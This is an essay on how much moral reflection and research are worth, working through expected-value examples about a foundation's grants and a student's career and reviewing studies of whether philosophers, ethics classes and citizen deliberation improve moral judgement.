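The campaigns have an expected value of 38,000 QALYs on her present credences, so she should buy nets. A perfect answer to the question about hens would probably confirm this choice, in which case it would be worth nothing. But it has a 1 per cent chance of leading her to fund the campaigns instead, which would gain 3.7 million QALYs. The answer is therefore worth 0.01 × 3,700,000, or 37,000 QALYs. She can buy a QALY for $100, so she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for the answer.

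That sum is on top of the $10 million. If she had to take the money out of the grant, she should pay at most $2.7 million, or 27 per cent, because the remaining $7.3 million would then do 1.37 times as much expected good per dollar, which makes up for the loss.

The share is the same for any budget. A donor with $1,000 should pay up to $270 for the answer and one with a billion dollars up to $270 million, though the answer is equally hard to find for both. So large foundations have the most reason to pay for new moral research, while small donors will usually do better to read what already exists. MacAskill and colleagues say that foundations tend to pick a cause, such as education or climate change, and look for the best grants within it, but spend very little on deciding which cause matters most. The exception they mention is the Open Philanthropy Project, which advises the foundation Good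 Ventures and has put considerable work into comparing causes.

### When the answer may be wrong

Nobody becomes certain about hens by reading philosophy. Suppose that the leader can find out what most moral philosophers think about the question, and that the majority is right with probability *r*, whichever view is true. Only two outcomes would change what she does:

1. Hens matter, and the philosophers correctly think so. The chance of this is 0.01 × *r*, and she gains 3.7 million QALYs by switching. This contributes 37,000*r*.
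2. Hens don't matter, but the philosophers think they do. The chance of this is 0.99 × (1 − *r*), and she gives up 100,000 QALYs for nothing. This contributes −99,000 × (1 − *r*).

In every other case she buys nets, as she would have done without asking, so asking is worth 37,000*r* − 99,000 + 99,000*r*, or 136,000*r* − 99,000 QALYs.

If the philosophers are 90 per cent reliable, their opinion is worth 23,400 QALYs, or about $2.3 million. If they are 75 per cent reliable, it is worth 3,000 QALYs, or $300,000. (MacAskill and colleagues give 23,263 and 2,989 because they round intermediate results.) Below the break-even point of 99/136, or about 72.8 per cent, their opinion is worth nothing to her, because she should buy nets whatever they think. At 70 per cent, for example, a verdict in favour of the hens would raise her credence only to 2.3 per cent, short of the 2.6 per cent at which the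 campaigns become the better grant.

Reliability matters so much because she starts out almost sure that hens don't matter, so most verdicts in their favour would be wrong. Even if the philosophers are 90 per cent reliable, her credence that hens matter should be only one in twelve after such a verdict. She should still move the money, although it would probably be wasted.

MacAskill and colleagues assume that philosophers are equally likely to be right whether a practice is wrong or harmless, and leave open whether they more often condemn harmless practices or excuse wrong ones. Which error is more common makes a large difference to this decision. If philosophers recognise a real wrong with probability *h* and condemn a harmless practice with probability *f*, their opinion is worth 37,000*h* − 99,000*f* QALYs. Philosophers who recognised every real wrong but also condemned 40 per cent of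 harmless practices would be no use to her. If they missed half of all real wrongs but condemned only 5 per cent of harmless practices, their opinion would be worth 13,550 QALYs.

The 1 per cent credence is also invented, although MacAskill and colleagues chose it as a simplified version of what the Open Philanthropy Project's leaders could once have believed. The table shows the effect of changing it.

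| Credence that hens matter | Better grant without asking | Value of a perfect answer (QALYs) | Reliability needed for an answer to be worth anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Nets | 3,700 | 96% |
| 1% | Nets | 37,000 | 73% |
| 2% | Nets | 74,000 | 57% |
| 5% | Hens | 95,000 | 66% |
| 10% | Hens | 90,000 | 80% |
| 50% | Hens | 50,000 | 97% |

An answer is worth most to someone who is nearly indifferent between the two grants, not to someone who finds the two moral views equally plausible. A leader with a credence of 50 per cent is as unsure as anyone can be about hens, but she should clearly fund the campaigns, and hardly any argument would change that.

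Her credence should also reflect what she already knows about philosophers. MacAskill and colleagues say that philosophers are much more likely than the general public to think it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. If the leader knew that most philosophers held the view that favours the hens, and thought them 90 per cent reliable, her credence should already have risen from 1 to 8.3 per cent. She would then gain nothing by asking them, and should fund the campaigns straight away.

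### The same offer under My Favourite Theory

These figures assume that the leader maximises expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and colleagues do not work through the example for someone who follows My Favourite Theory, so what follows is an inference from their numbers.

Suppose the leader judges the offer of a perfect answer by her favourite theory, on which caging hens doesn't matter. There is a 99 per cent chance that the answer would leave her plans unchanged, and a 1 per cent chance that it would persuade her to give up 100,000 QALYs for something that is worthless on her present theory. On that theory, the answer has an expected value of −1,000 QALYs, so she should refuse it even if it is free, and should pay up to $100,000 to avoid hearing it.

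She can avoid this conclusion by using her theory to judge only what happens if the theory is true. A perfect answer could then never convert her, so it is worth nothing, as it was for the minister. Russell gives a good reason for a restriction of this kind: it would be irrational to be guided by a theory in situations where it is false.

MacAskill and colleagues need the same restriction to get their $3.7 million. Without it, the leader would apply each theory to every possible outcome of asking. If hens don't matter, the plan to ask and then follow the answer would have an expected value of 99,000 QALYs, because of the 1 per cent chance of wasting the grant. If hens matter, it would be worth 0.99 × 100,000 + 0.01 × 3,800,000, or 137,000. Weighting these values by her credences gives 99,380, less than the 100,000 she could get by buying nets without asking. The restriction seems right here,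 since she wants to know how much good her grant will actually do. But Russell's objection that they take their decision rule for granted is fair, because the value of the answer depends heavily on how she applies the rule.

In this case, the philosophers' verdict would make no difference to a follower of My Favourite Theory unless they were more than 99 per cent reliable. Only then could it lead her to find it most probable that hens are important.

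### How many years to spend studying ethics

People can also spend time to get moral information. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, Sophie, a bright student from a poor British family, is choosing between two careers. As a lawyer, she could improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30 per cent each, with each improvement counting as 0.3 of saving a life. As a charity worker, she could save a hundred strangers in developing countries but could do nothing for her family. She is 95 per cent confident that benefiting her family is a hundred times as important as benefiting strangers, and 5 per cent confident that the two are equally important.

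If saving a stranger is worth 1 unit on the partial view, the legal career is worth 0.3 × 22 × 100, or 660. The charity career is worth 100 on the partial view and 10,000 on the impartial one, so its expected value is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10,000, or 595. On these figures, she should become a lawyer. If she discovered that the impartial view was right, she would gain 9,340 units by choosing the charity career instead. Learning for certain which view is right is therefore worth 0.05 × 9,340, or 467 units, as much as 28 years of legal work. If she has forty working years, she should be willing to spend up to 41 per cent of them, or a little over sixteen, on finding out.

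This does not mean that she should study for sixteen years. People often do more good later in their careers, when they have more experience and influence. If she started late because of her studies, she would lose those most valuable years at the end. The 41 per cent is therefore a share of her lifetime impact. If her impact grew steadily each year from nothing, she would lose that share by giving up about nine years. Some careers might also close to her if she waited too long.

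MacAskill and colleagues find it plausible that better moral understanding could lead someone to do ten times as much good, perhaps because she came to care more about future people and worked on climate change instead of a domestic issue. They say it would then be worth studying for half her working life, even if people usually do 80 per cent of their good in the second half. She would keep only a fifth of her impact but multiply it by ten. This assumes that the tenfold gain is certain. If study might instead leave her plans unchanged, the chance of the gain has to be at least 44 per cent for her to break even (0.2 × (1 + 9 × 0.44) ≈ 1), which seems higher than any course of study is likely to offer.

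### Comparing the old view with the new one

The figure of sixteen years for Sophie also assumes that benefits to her family are worth the same number of units on both views. On that assumption, if she becomes impartial, she concludes that strangers matter a hundred times more than she had thought. But she could equally well conclude that her relatives matter a hundred times less. The charity career would then be worth 100 units on the impartial view and the legal career 6.6, so a perfect answer would be worth 0.05 × 93.4, or 4.67 units. She should give up no more than three and a half months to get it.

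Sophie's evidence and options have not changed. MacAskill and colleagues face the same choice when they compare views about animals. Someone who comes to think all animals equal may decide either that animals matter more or that people matter less. They consider both comparisons permissible and treat the two versions as different theories, each of which can have some credence. If Sophie divided her 5 per cent equally between two such versions, a perfect answer would be worth nearly eleven years, almost entirely because of the version with the higher stakes. This approach is at least consistent, but it requires her to answer another difficult moral question, how plausible each version is, before she can know how long to study.

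Harris's essay on what it is worth to learn how to decide leaves out information about value, partly because the worth of such information may not be well defined without comparisons between theories. In a later essay, Harris argues that these comparisons are only sometimes possible. The formula gives no answer for a person whose theories cannot be compared.

### Possibilities nobody has listed

To use the formula, the decision-maker has to list the possible answers in advance. The foundation's leader considers only two values for a hen's year outside a cage. If she investigated, she might arrive at a third value, find a better grant she had never considered, or discover a moral problem that nobody has noticed. The formula leaves out these possibilities, so it often underestimates the value of reflection.

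*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) models one way this happens. In its example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange they have found. They seem to have to either fight over it or cut it in half. But when they think about why they want it, they realise that the arborist cares mainly about the seeds and the baker about the rind, so both can have nearly everything they want.

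Someone who distinguishes the ways a vaguely described option might turn out can choose the best of them instead of accepting their average value. Suppose that a plan worth 10 could be carried out in two equally likely ways, and that on reflection one is worth 14 and the other 6. The person can then choose the one worth 14. The larger of two unequal numbers is above their average, and London and Mohseni use this fact to prove that refining one's values has positive expected value if it costs nothing and the person thinks the alternatives might differ in value.

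The proof also requires that the value she now places on the plan equal the value she expects to place on it after reflecting. This is reasonable for someone who trusts her later judgement, but it excludes anyone who expects reflection to make her like the plan for bad reasons. London and Mohseni are also concerned with people who, like the baker, are working out commitments they already have, not with people whose preferences are transformed. Their theorem is therefore a good argument for thinking harder about what one wants a grant to achieve, but a weaker argument for investigating a view that one now thinks is almost certainly false.

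They can use a single catch-all to represent the options that nobody has thought of, which reflection then divides into particular options. But the decision-maker has to assign a value to the catch-all beforehand, and it's unclear what she could base that value on.

An inquiry might also produce answers that are too vague to use. Rosenqvist (2024), in *William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, Moral Uncertainty*, calls the discussion of moral information "eye-opening" but asks what to do with a claim like the one that people and animals should sometimes be treated differently, depending on the context. This could well be true, but it doesn't help anyone rank two grants. Rosenqvist thinks that someone with such a claim should either find out more or ignore it for practical purposes. A year of study that produced only claims like this would be worth nothing to the foundation, even if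 they were all correct.

### Mistaking a change of mind for progress

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people use their own past experience to estimate how much they might learn from studying ethics. Someone who has studied ethics can count the months she spent on it and the times she changed her view, then estimate how much each change affected the value of her decisions. Someone who has not studied ethics can use the experience of people who have.

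The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that such changes might be evidence of overconfidence rather than learning. A student who is sure of one theory in January and of another in June has probably been too sure both times. MacAskill and colleagues accept that people often react too strongly to new moral arguments, but reply that overconfidence can also stop people from changing their minds when they should, as can self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo. They add that people who study moral philosophy encounter more arguments, and therefore more evidence, than they otherwise would. They also point to views that are more common among philosophers, such as the view that people in rich countries have significant obligations to strangers.

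The reply shows that a person's record could mislead her in either direction, but does not give her a better estimate. More arguments help only if she weighs them reasonably well. A view's popularity among philosophers is weak evidence that study leads people to it, since people who already held it may have been more likely to take up philosophy.

A leader who misjudges how reliable the philosophers are can do worse by asking them than by not asking. If she knows their reliability, the value of asking never falls below zero, because she can ignore them. But suppose she thinks they are 90 per cent reliable when the true figure is 70 per cent. She will follow a verdict in favour of the hens when she should have ignored it, so asking loses an expected 3,800 QALYs (136,000 × 0.7 − 99,000). If the true figure is 60 per cent, the expected loss is 17,400 QALYs. She might also have paid up to $2.3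 million for the advice.

### What information is worth and what it costs

The formula gives the most a person should be willing to spend on information, but she may not need to spend that much. Jonny could probably look up the weather for free, even though the forecast is worth $5 to him. Similarly, Sophie might learn most of what she needs in a few years.

London and Mohseni give a rule for when to stop reflecting. If every round of reflection requires the same sacrifice and each is expected to bring less than the last, a person should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is greater than the sacrifice. Under the assumptions that made a perfect answer worth sixteen years, suppose that each year of study would give Sophie half of the remaining improvement. She would do best to study for three years, and a fourth would make almost no difference.

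Much moral information costs less than a large research programme. The foundation's leader could read the main arguments about animals in a few weeks, and if they were 75 per cent reliable, they would be worth $300,000 to her. So the first few weeks of reflection may be well worthwhile even if a large programme would not be. She therefore has to judge the programme by how much it would add to what she could learn by reading, not by what a perfect answer would be worth.

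### Whether the world spends too little

MacAskill and colleagues end their book by applying this reasoning to the whole world. They estimate that less than 0.05 per cent of the world's annual product of $127 trillion, or at most about $60 billion a year, is spent on work on what people ought to do. They base this on Britain, where the government spent £772 billion in 2016. About £300 million of that, or 0.04 per cent, went through the research councils to the humanities and the economic and social sciences, and most of it paid for empirical work. They also expect governments to spend a larger share on normative research than the private sector does, and rich countries a larger share than poor ones. So they think it would be very surprising if the world spent more than 0.05 per cent.

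This estimate is probably too high for academic research. Government spending is only part of the British economy, so £300 million would be an even smaller share of GDP. But people in churches, courts, parliaments and hospital ethics committees also think about what they ought to do, and the research councils fund almost none of that. If all of it counts as moral reflection, the figure could be well over 0.05 per cent. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the world neglects moral philosophy than that it neglects moral questions in general.

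They conclude that further normative research is "one of the most important moral priorities of our time", and find it plausible that working out what matters most is the greatest priority. They reason that new moral information, if it influences society, affects the value of everything people go on to do. On this reasoning, if the world spent another 0.05 per cent of its economic output on normative research, everything else it did would have to become only about 0.05 per cent more valuable to make up for the cost.

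However, to be a top priority, the research has to do more good than the best alternatives, many of which do much more good than average spending. The foundation's leader compares moral information with bed nets, and a government or donor would have to make a similar comparison. That would require knowing how reliable additional research is, how likely people are to act on it, and how much the next billion dollars would add to what philosophers will discover anyway. Besides Locke, Marx and Mill, MacAskill and colleagues point to the influence of Aristotle, Confucius, the Buddha and Peter Singer, but none of these cases shows that a larger research budget would have produced more such people.

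The world spends so little on moral research that there is a case for spending more, at least until the results become disappointing. But low spending is not a reason to put moral research ahead of malaria nets or pandemic prevention without some evidence that it is reliable enough. Philosophers who were right 72 per cent of the time would be worth nothing to the foundation's leader, however little everyone else spent on ethics.

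## Testing whether reflection improves moral judgement

The foundation's leader has no list of correct moral answers to mark philosophers against, and if she had one she wouldn't need them. She therefore needs indirect evidence of whether they pass the break-even point of about 73 per cent.

If reflection improves judgement, people should contradict themselves less often afterwards. But a racist's judgement doesn't improve just because his views become more consistent, and a woman who notices that she pampers her dog while eating pigs can resolve the inconsistency by caring less about the dog. Reflection should also make people less sensitive to morally irrelevant factors, such as the order in which they hear about two cases. This is fairly easy to measure, but a bigot who never changes his mind would score very well, and researchers have to decide for themselves which factors are irrelevant.

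More accurate factual beliefs would be another good sign. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress*, a forum essay, suggests that people could settle almost all moral disagreements by discovering facts, such as how to compare the experiences of different beings. But nobody yet knows how to discover many of the facts it mentions. The essay also concedes that evidence seems unable to support or refute some basic moral claims, and that there is no theory of what makes a good argument for such claims.

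If there are moral truths, people who investigate them separately should tend to reach the same conclusions, though they might also agree because they had the same teachers. People who have reflected well should also still accept their new views years later. But people can easily pass this second test without having reflected well. Carlsmith's altruist, who becomes an egoist after reading a novel, would go on endorsing egoism. A new view that someone abandons within months was probably not a discovery, so failing the test is more informative than passing it.

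### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. They found that order affected all the groups about equally, although moral philosophers spend their careers reflecting and so ought to be hard to sway with irrelevant details. Order also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. 62 per cent of the philosophers endorsed it when the cases came in one order, and 46 per cent when they came in the other.

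The philosophers may have answered too quickly. In a larger 2015 study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 other academics. They asked half of each group to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest.

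Participants in one study rated two actions. In the switch case, a person diverts a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. In the push case, he saves the five by pushing a hiker into its path. The two actions were rated equally good or bad by 24 per cent of participants who saw the switch case first and 45 per cent of those who saw it second. Philosophers were no less affected by the order than other academics, and neither expertise in these very problems nor instructions to reflect made a detectable difference to the effect. Reflection did lead participants to distinguish between the actions more often. Those told to reflect gave both the same rating 39 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for everyone else (these figures include a version with a trapdoor instead of a push).

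Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everybody. Among the philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, compared with 32 per cent when the same options were worded in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent.

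These results show that the philosophers were at best slightly more reliable than chance in such cases, even though nobody knows the right answer. The wording can't change which programme is better. If the gamble is better, the philosophers were right 79 per cent of the time with one wording and 32 per cent with the other, which averages 55.5 per cent. If the safe programme is better, they were right 44.5 per cent of the time on average.

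But both programmes save the same number of people on average, so perhaps neither choice is a mistake. A small influence also matters most when the options are nearly balanced. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, argue that order affects only judgements about actions that people normally find acceptable. This roughly fits the 2015 results, where the rating of the switch case moved by one point on a seven-point scale and that of the push by only 0.3. People's firmest moral judgements are probably more stable than these experiments suggest.

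Later work has been a little more favourable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on ethicists and laypeople. Framing influenced both groups overall, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. In one case, a man can save five swimmers by diverting a shark towards a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to approve when the question mentioned saving the swimmers rather than killing the fisherman, while the ethicists showed no significant effect. Wiegmann told Schwitzgebel that this result would not survive a correction for the number of tests.

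All these experiments measure a minute or two of thought about a puzzle, whereas a foundation would be paying for months of reading and argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still expect that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem, would give the same answer whichever order the cases came in, but they have no evidence of a level of expertise at which the order effect disappears.

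### A class on eating meat

Longer reflection can change what people do as well as what they say. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students at a Californian university to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article and discussed it for 50 minutes, and could also watch a video. They then examined 13,642 food receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be full meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that studied meat and did not change in the group that studied charity.

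All the teaching assistants in the meat classes were vegetarians, and many of the students had watched at least some of a video with footage of factory farms. To test whether the assistants or the video explained the result, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, taught 730 more students, mostly with assistants who ate meat, and showed the video to only half of the classes. The share of students who thought it unethical to eat factory-farmed meat rose from 37 per cent before the class to 54 per cent afterwards, and the video made no detectable difference to their opinions. Among the 113 students whose receipts were available, the share of purchases that included meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent, while it stayed at about 30 per cent among 226 students who had not taken the class. The drop was larger among those who saw the video, and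 barely statistically significant among those who didn't.

An argument and an hour's discussion can affect what people buy for lunch, at least for some weeks. It is less clear that the students' moral judgement improved. The share with the right answer rose by 17 points if eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and fell by 17 points if it isn't, and the receipts would look the same either way. The students also read only one side, although their teaching assistants raised objections in discussion. A more informative experiment would give a second group an equally skilful argument for a conclusion that nearly everyone rejects. If those students changed their views just as much, the class would have shown that students are easy to persuade, not that they can recognise a good argument.

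Some of the influence seems to have been social. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. In one class 5 per cent pledged, and in another 79 per cent. An assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced that he or she would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. All the students had read the same argument for vegetarianism, by Rachels, so its strength cannot explain so large a difference between classes.

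The effect may not last, either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante in which economics students learned about the climate and health effects of meat. The share of their meals that contained meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then gradually returned to roughly its old level over the academic year. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025) reports a much larger effect over a shorter period. In that study, 72.7 per cent of British students who watched a video on meat and the environment chose a meat-free meal, compared with 29.4 per cent of those who saw a different video. But one meal choice is weak evidence of what the students would think a year later.

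### How ethicists behave

If a few hours of ethics can change behaviour, a career in ethics might change it more. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) combined 17 measures of conduct, including whether professors voted, answered students' emails, gave blood and left rubbish in conference rooms. On average, ethicists did the wrong thing 30.1 per cent of the time and other philosophers 31.0 per cent. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries.

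Ethicists hold stricter moral opinions than other professors. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, slightly more than the other philosophers and slightly less than the professors outside philosophy. Sixty-six per cent of the ethicists said they gave at least 3 per cent of their income to charity, compared with 42 per cent of the other philosophers. But when the researchers promised half of the professors a $10 donation to charity for returning the survey, the offer made the other philosophers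 somewhat more likely to reply and had no effect on the ethicists.

Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey in mainland China and again found little difference between ethicists and other professors on most issues. Only 368 of the 4,482 professors they contacted replied, and ethicists were about three times as likely to reply as the others, so the groups may not be comparable. They also describe an earlier replication in German-speaking countries, where ethicists behaved no better overall but held stricter views about meat and reported eating less of it.

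The evidence on ethicists' conduct does not settle whether their moral views are correct, since a doctor who smokes can still be right about smoking. Hou and colleagues set out four possibilities that Schwitzgebel and Rust had distinguished: reflection might improve both opinions and conduct, lead people to truths they then ignore, give them excuses for what they already do, or have no real effect on opinions or conduct. The evidence counts mainly against the first, and it gives a donor a reason to doubt that people will act on moral findings. The ethicists' strictness about meat at least makes it unlikely that they are only looking for excuses, since many of them often eat meat themselves.

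### Talking it over with strangers

Mill thought that people correct their errors through discussion, and Stanford researchers have tested this with representative groups of citizens. For *America in One Room*, they and the research organisation NORC brought 526 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the voters read balanced briefings, talked in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed. The voters rated 47 policy proposals before and after the weekend, and a control group of 844 voters filled in the same questionnaires at home. Discussion seems to matter, because in earlier experiments people who only received information hardly changed their minds.

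*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that Republicans and Democrats began at opposite extremes on 26 of the proposals, and that the parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of them. Some changes were as large as 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the harshest immigration measures and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution, while the control group barely moved.

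A similar event in Pennsylvania in June 2025 also changed opinions in both political directions. Good Good Good's *This study put 200 voters together for days on end* reports that support for free tuition at public colleges fell from about 60 to 46 per cent, while support for more early voting rose from 61 to 71 per cent. Support for stricter voter identification rose from 68 to 73 per cent, mostly because Democrats changed their minds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) adds that participants left with more confidence in American democracy.

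People who give up positions that suit their own party are probably responding to something other than loyalty. That is encouraging, but the right answer need not lie between the parties' positions. If slaveholders and abolitionists had met halfway in 1850, they would have been less polarised, but their compromise would still have been terrible. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, suggest checking whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom or moves everyone in parallel. If everyone shifts by the same amount, the cause could be something in the briefing or the mood of the room. People who began with the same view and ended with different ones are more likely to have weighed the arguments for themselves, though not necessarily well.

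Ten months later, the voters who had gone to Dallas had largely returned to their old positions, and their remaining changes were no longer distinguishable from the control group's. Fishkin and colleagues say this doesn't matter if the purpose is to learn what the public thinks while the arguments are fresh. It matters more to someone who hopes for lasting moral improvement. Yet a year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among those who had gone to Dallas, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement, but a Trump supporter would be unlikely to count the difference as evidence of better judgement.

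### How far philosophers agree

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers about central philosophical questions, and 1,785 replied. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Many of the respondents not shown in it rejected the alternatives or were undecided.

| Question | Most common answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| First-trimester abortion | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% |
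| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% |
| Diverting the trolley | Divert it, 63% | Don't, 13% |
| Moral realism | True, 62% | False, 26% |
| Pushing the man off the footbridge | Don't push, 56% | Push, 22% |
| Eating animals | Eating meat is fine, 48% | Vegetarianism, 27%; veganism, 18% |
| Ethical theory | Virtue ethics, 37% | Deontology, 32%; consequentialism, 31% |

If one of the three ethical theories is right, at most 37 per cent of these philosophers favour it, so someone who adopted the theory of a philosopher picked at random would probably end up with a false one. Few other experts disagree this much about the foundations of their subject. The philosophers agree more about capital punishment, where one picked at random would be right 75 per cent of the time if the majority is right.

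A majority can be more reliable than its members. If 101 people each have a 55 per cent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But if each has a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 16 per cent of the time. So a small bias that everyone shares can make a large group usually wrong. Philosophers read the same books and often learn from the same people, so their errors are far from independent.

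The answer also depends on which philosophers one asks. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose to teach meat ethics partly because philosophers who write about it widely agree that typical North Americans ought to eat less factory-farmed meat. Nearly half of the philosophers in the broader PhilPapers survey accepted eating meat. The foundation's leader could try to find out whether study convinced the specialists by asking them what they believed before they began. Asking people who took up the subject expecting to defend eating meat would be better still.

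### Reformers who favoured eugenics

In the early twentieth century, many of the best-educated Americans came to believe that the state should stop "unfit" people from having children. The historian Thomas Leonard shows in *Illiberal Reformers* (2016) how common this view was among progressive economists and social reformers, many of whom also wanted safer factories and higher wages. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one, in the case of a young woman, Carrie Buck. The majority included Louis Brandeis, a leading progressive. American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people.

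These reformers had reflected, and they would have passed several of the tests. Their argument was fairly consistent, since it extended governments' existing public health powers to heredity. They believed the latest science supported them, experts in several countries agreed with them, and many still held the same opinion twenty years later. The most persistent opposition came from Catholics, whom many reformers thought backward.

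Much of the mistake was factual. Eugenicists greatly exaggerated how far poverty and low intelligence were inherited, and officials misjudged the people in front of them. Carrie Buck's daughter, whom the state had presented as the third generation of "imbeciles" in her family, later made her school's honour roll. But more accurate genetics would not have justified operating on people against their will, so the reformers also made a moral mistake. The experts' agreement was weak evidence because they relied on the same studies and moved in the same circles. People like Buck, who had the most to lose, took no part in the discussion.

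Eugenics shows that reflection can give educated people a reason to do something cruel that they might not otherwise have considered. An estimate of reflection's reliability therefore has to count the wrongs it has encouraged as well as those it has exposed. The case doesn't show that reflection generally makes views worse, because other reflective people condemned eugenics at the time.

### Intuitions that evolution shaped

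Sharon Street raises a more general doubt in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has strongly influenced what people find valuable. Ancestors who thought they had reason to protect their children and return favours left more descendants than those who did not. A moral realist has to explain how this influence relates to moral truth. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had pushed people towards true moral beliefs. A realist who says that evolution favoured people because they could detect moral truths is making a scientific claim, and there is a simpler explanation. Such beliefs led people to behave in ways that helped them reproduce.

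Reflection doesn't obviously improve moral judgement, because people can only test their moral judgements against other moral judgements they hold, and evolution has influenced those too. If all of these judgements are unreliable, making them consistent won't bring anybody closer to the truth.

David Enoch has developed the main realist reply, which is that a third factor can connect evolved beliefs with moral facts. If survival is generally good, and evolution leads people to value what helps them survive, then their moral beliefs will often be true even though they never detected a moral fact. Reflection can then correct the remaining errors. Street objects that this reply assumes a moral truth, that survival is good, to show that moral beliefs are reliable. A realist can answer that any defence of the reliability of eyesight also has to rely on some observations. That is a fair point,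 but people can check their eyesight by predicting what they will bump into, and there is no comparable check on the belief that survival is good.

Street is an anti-realist, and her argument is not a problem for people who think values depend on their own attitudes. Even a realist who accepts Enoch's reply can use Street's argument to decide which intuitions to trust less. Evolution would probably have left people fairly indifferent to hens whether or not hens matter, so the foundation's leader should give little weight to the mere feeling that they don't. There may still be good arguments for the same conclusion.

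### Advice from AI systems

If human brains limit moral reflection, more capable minds might improve it. Forethought quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who speculates that even the most celebrated philosophers may be like "dogs walking on their hind legs", barely able to do philosophy at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human, and that each person will be able to run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points. They think this would help most with factual mistakes and with errors of reasoning that people recognise once someone points them out. People could still disagree if they started from different values.

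Early experiments mostly tested how people react to AI advice, or how stable the advice is. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o slightly above that of the philosopher who writes The New York Times's ethics column. But people can approve of bad advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that several language models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and that most tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Those models are well out of date, and newer ones may do better. A user can check for this by asking a question in both wordings and ignoring the advice if it changes. This is harder with a human adviser because she remembers her first answer.

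### Putting a rough number on reliability

An estimate of how reliable reflection is needs to specify the kind of reflection and the question it is meant to answer, because checking whether a policy rests on a false belief about hens deserves more trust than choosing between ethical theories. Disagreement can then put an upper limit on the estimate. If competent people split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, their average reliability on it is at most 60 per cent. Their reliability may be lower if changing the wording reverses many of their answers.

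Next she can use history. Suppose she lists ten moral questions that people once disputed and that she is now confident about, and finds that the most reflective people of the time were mostly right about seven. By Laplace's rule, the chance that they would be right about another is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 67 per cent. She should include cases like eugenics, which many reflective people supported, as well as ones where a few philosophers were ahead of everyone else. The estimate also depends on her present values, so someone who doubts those values altogether can't rely on it.

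The foundation's leader should record which kinds of mistake the reflective people made. Suppose five of the ten practices were wrong and five were harmless. If the reflective people condemned four of the wrong practices and two of the harmless ones, the same rule gives them a 71 per cent chance of recognising a wrong and a 43 per cent chance of condemning something harmless. If they condemned two of the wrong practices and none of the harmless ones, the figures are 43 and 14 per cent. They judged seven of the ten practices correctly in both cases, but their advice would be worth nothing to her in the first and about $170,000 in the second, because she stands to lose so much from false alarms. Ten practices are far too few for precise estimates, so she should try a range of figures and see whether her decision changes.

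Finally, she should lower the figure if there are signs that the people reflecting are only rationalising. One sign is that their principles change to suit their reactions. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, 22 per cent of philosophers who had read about a man being pushed to his death said that harming someone face to face is better than doing it impersonally, compared with 32 per cent of those who had read about a man being dropped through a trapdoor. The choice of scenario had no detectable effect on other academics. Philosophical training may make it easier to find a principle that fits what one already feels.

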